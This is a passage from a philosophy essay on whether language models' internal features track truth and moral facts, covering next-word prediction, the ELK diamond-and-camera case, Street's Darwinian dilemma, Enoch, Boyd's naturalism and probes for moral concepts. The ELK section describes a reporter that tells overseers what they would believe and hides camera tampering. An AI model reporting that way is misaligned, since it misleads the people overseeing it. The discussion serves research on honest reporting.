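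The ambiguity matters less for explaining success than it does in the philosophy of mind. Millikan and Neander agree about what the frog will do when someone throws it a pellet, and disagree only about whether to call it a mistake. On Millikan's theory, a state can represent food without tracking food in a place full of pellets, because tracking requires the response to follow the property even when the usual cues change. So even if a selection history settles what a feature represents, we still have to test whether the feature tracks it.

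### Learning from what people write

Language models first learn to predict the next word (or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. The loss compares the model's prediction with the word somebody wrote. Suppose 70 percent of sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra", and 30 percent with "Sydney". A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 on that word. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39. Training therefore favours the model that reproduces the common mistake.

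*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) concludes that this stage favours probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Truth and probability are correlated, but the model's updates depend on probability. In Sober's terms, there may be selection of true sentences, but selection only for likely ones.

Facts still help determine which words are likely. For example, people usually name Canberra as Australia's capital because it is the capital. Text on some subjects would be hard to predict without representing what it describes. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that a model could learn the rules of a game from enough records of play. Networks trained on Othello moves do learn something about the board, although Vafa and colleagues found that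 they can confuse boards that allow the same next moves.

Companies then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* says that this stage tends to remove false or incoherent answers because they are false or incoherent. That is plausible when raters can recognize such answers. But the model is also rewarded for a false answer that a rater believes, and it gets no reward for a true one that a rater disbelieves. The ratings therefore select for answers people approve of, and being true helps an answer only to the extent that it leads people to approve.

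### Reporting the truth or reporting a belief

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical case where this difference could be dangerous. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions, and people use it to find actions that lead to good-looking results. Some actions would produce such results by tampering with the cameras. The model may contain the information that this has happened even though the predicted video looks fine.

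In their main example, the cameras watch a diamond. The obvious remedy is to train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. Researchers train it on situations that people understand, using those people's answers as labels. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* reports the information about the diamond in the predictor's state. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

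| Situation | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera working | there | there | there |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | stolen | stolen | stolen |
| Diamond stolen, camera showing a fake picture | there | stolen | there |

If the training set contains only the first two situations, both reporters get every answer right and have the same loss. If the third situation occurs in 20 of 1,000 training examples, the human simulator still matches every label, but the direct translator matches only 980. More examples of the same kind would make the human simulator's advantage more certain. Careful labelling can remove that advantage, but then the two reporters just have the same loss again.

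Something other than the labels could break the tie, such as a preference for simple reporters. This might help if direct translation were simpler than simulating a person, but the reverse might be true. Another proposal starts from the fact that a human simulator's answers depend only on what a person could see. It rewards reporters whose answers are harder to predict from that information, in the hope that the extra variation comes from facts about the diamond. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a way around this. When the video leaves several possibilities open, a reporter could pick one by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers, which would make its answers vary a great deal without making them more honest.

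Teleosemantics doesn't distinguish the two reporters either. On Millikan's theory, we would ask what had to be the case for a reporter's answers to earn their reward. The answers had to match what the human believed, and in the training set this meant they also matched the facts about the diamond. Whichever of these conditions we choose, it applies to both reporters, because they earned the same rewards in the same situations. Yet only one of them would warn us about the theft. They differ in what their answers depend on, which we could find out by changing the diamond while keeping the video the same.

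### Street's dilemma

Researchers can check a reporter by opening the vault, but nobody knows of a comparable way to check a moral judgment. Suppose that nearly all the texts in a training set condemn lending money at interest, as many medieval authors did. A feature that responds to moneylending and makes words of condemnation more likely would lower the loss, so training would keep it whether or not moneylending is wrong. People's judgments would fully explain why the feature is useful.

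Sharon Street (2006) made a similar argument about people in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She criticises the view that some truths about value hold independently of everyone's attitudes. We call this view moral realism here, although her argument covers all reasons for action, not only moral ones. She begins by arguing that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, people nearly everywhere think they have stronger obligations to their own children than to strangers. If we had evolved to be more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, we would probably have different considered views about infanticide.

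A realist then has to say how this influence relates to the independent truths. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our judgments in directions that have nothing to do with those truths, and the two would match only by an unlikely coincidence. Street argues that reflection can't correct this, because we can assess one value judgment only by relying on others, and evolution influenced those too.

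The alternative is that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. Her rival hypothesis, the adaptive link account, is that value judgments helped our ancestors by connecting situations with useful responses. People who thought they should care for their children cared for them, and so left more descendants. This explanation doesn't require independent truths about value. It also explains why people make judgments that many of us now reject, such as that outsiders deserve worse treatment, and why nobody thinks they should scream at an object because it is purple.

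Street's argument resembles van Fraassen's explanation of why the mouse runs from the cat, but she doesn't apply it to noticing predators. She accepts that noticing predators helps an animal because predators can eat it, so any explanation of why noticing them is useful has to mention them. But she says we can explain why caring for children was useful without mentioning that one ought to care for them.

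The same comparison applies to language models. To explain why a model has a useful feature for planets, we would start with what people write about planets, and then explain that partly by the planets themselves. To explain a feature that responds to wrongdoing, we would start with what people write about wrongdoing. Moral truths would be part of the explanation only if they help to explain what people think, and training a model on human judgments can't settle whether they do.

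### A common cause

In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) accepts that realists must explain why our beliefs about value correlate with independent truths, and he offers an explanation in which neither causes the other. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution gave us beliefs that tended to promote survival, such as the belief that we should look after our children. Because survival is good, many of those beliefs are at least roughly true. This is called a third-factor explanation because survival connects the beliefs with the truths. Enoch compares the correlation to a pre-established harmony, like two clocks that agree because somebody set them both correctly.

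Street says that a realist who accepts any relation between evolution and moral truth must accept the tracking account. Enoch's proposal seems to be a counterexample, because it doesn't require evolution to have responded to moral truths. But a critic will ask how Enoch knows that survival is good. If he knows it because it seems obvious, evolution would have made it seem obvious whether or not it was true. Enoch's defenders can reply that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without at some point relying on observation. The comparison is imperfect, because observation also lets us explain in detail how objects affect our eyes, whereas on Enoch's view the moral truths affect nothing.

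If Enoch is right, a language model's moral features would also correlate with moral truth, but less closely than people's judgments do. Suppose that people's yes-or-no moral judgments are true 80 percent of the time and a feature matches those judgments 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the feature is right in 74 percent of cases: 72 percent where it matches a true judgment and 2 percent where it differs from a false one. A feature that matched people's judgments perfectly would still be right only 80 percent of the time.

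The feature still wouldn't track moral truth, because the truth would have no influence on it. The correlation would depend on survival and goodness continuing to go together, so it could fail when what helps people survive isn't what they ought to do.

### If moral properties affect people

Moral naturalists reject the assumption that moral properties have no effects. Richard Boyd's 1988 essay "How to be a Moral Realist", which Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, calls the manifesto of Cornell realism, treats goodness as something we can investigate much as we investigate health. Boyd takes goodness to be a cluster of things, such as friendship and cooperation, that meet human needs and tend to support one another. Boyd (1991) argues that such clusters can be real kinds even when they are social. We discover what belongs to them by investigation rather than deciding it by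 convention, because the causal structure of the world makes some clusters useful for explanation and others not.

Boyd also holds that, roughly, a term refers to a kind if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. If cruelty causes suffering, and the suffering leads people to complain, write and change their minds, then cruelty helps to shape what people say about it, and so can shape the text a model learns from. A feature in the model could then track cruelty through people's judgments, as the tumour classifier could track metastasis through the pathologists' labels.

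This is the most promising answer for a realist about learned moral concepts, because it gives the moral property a causal role. But the influence is uneven. If the people who suffered most from some practice could not read or write, their suffering had less effect on the texts. A feature learned from those texts might respond much more strongly to harm done to some people than to the same harm done to others. Researchers could test for this by changing only the victim's group in a story and measuring how much the feature's response changes.

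Street replies to naturalists that even if moral facts are identical with certain natural facts, we still have to find out which ones, and we do so using the same value judgments that evolution has influenced. If goodness is one natural property and our judgments follow another, we may never notice. It is also hard to see how knowing which natural property goodness is could have helped our ancestors survive.

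Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related problem with a story about Moral Twin Earth, where a different natural property governs people's use of the word "good". If reference depends only on what governs a word's use, "good" refers to different things on the two planets. A visitor who argued with the inhabitants about what is good would be talking about a different property, yet they would seem to really disagree. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Pekka Väyrynen replies that the objection overlooks Boyd's further requirement that the causal processes tend to make what people say true. A language model trained on Moral Twin Earth's texts would learn a different feature from a model trained on ours, and its success at predicting those texts would look just as impressive.

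Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, says that Timothy Williamson's recent book also answers Street's criticism of the Cornell realists. Clarke-Doane raises a different problem: knowing the facts about what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. Likewise, a model could have a feature that tracks moral facts perfectly and still not act on it.

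### Moral features in language models

Researchers have started to look for moral concepts inside language models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that people's moral thinking draws on a few basic concerns. The paper covers six of these concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each one, it pairs sentences that express the concern with similar but morally neutral sentences.

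They ran every sentence through the model, recorded the model's internal numbers at each of 16 layers, and averaged them over the whole sentence to get 2,048 numbers per layer. They then trained a linear probe to separate the moral sentences from the neutral ones. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. With six concerns and 16 layers, each model has 96 such directions, which researchers can compare to see, for example, whether loyalty lies closer to authority than to care.

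If a probe does well on new sentences, the model's internal numbers contain information about whether a sentence expresses a certain concern, but that information might not affect the model's answers. To find out, researchers would have to change the numbers along the probe's direction and see whether the model's moral judgments change. Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test when they removed the waves from their network for clock arithmetic.

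The probe might also be responding to vocabulary. "She betrayed her friend" describes disloyalty, but "her accent betrayed her" doesn't, so a probe that responded equally to both would be detecting a word rather than a moral concept. A probe trained to separate moral sentences from neutral ones also learns to detect that loyalty is at issue, but it might not distinguish loyalty from betrayal.

Even a feature that passed all these tests would first of all be evidence about human moral psychology. Moral Foundations Theory describes what people care about, not whether they are right to care about it. Street would expect a model that learns from human writing to represent loyalty to one's own group, since evolution gave people strong feelings about it, and Boyd would expect the same if loyalty helps to meet human needs. To tell from the feature which of them is right, we would need cases where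 people's judgments differ from the moral truth, and we would have to use our own moral judgments to identify those cases.
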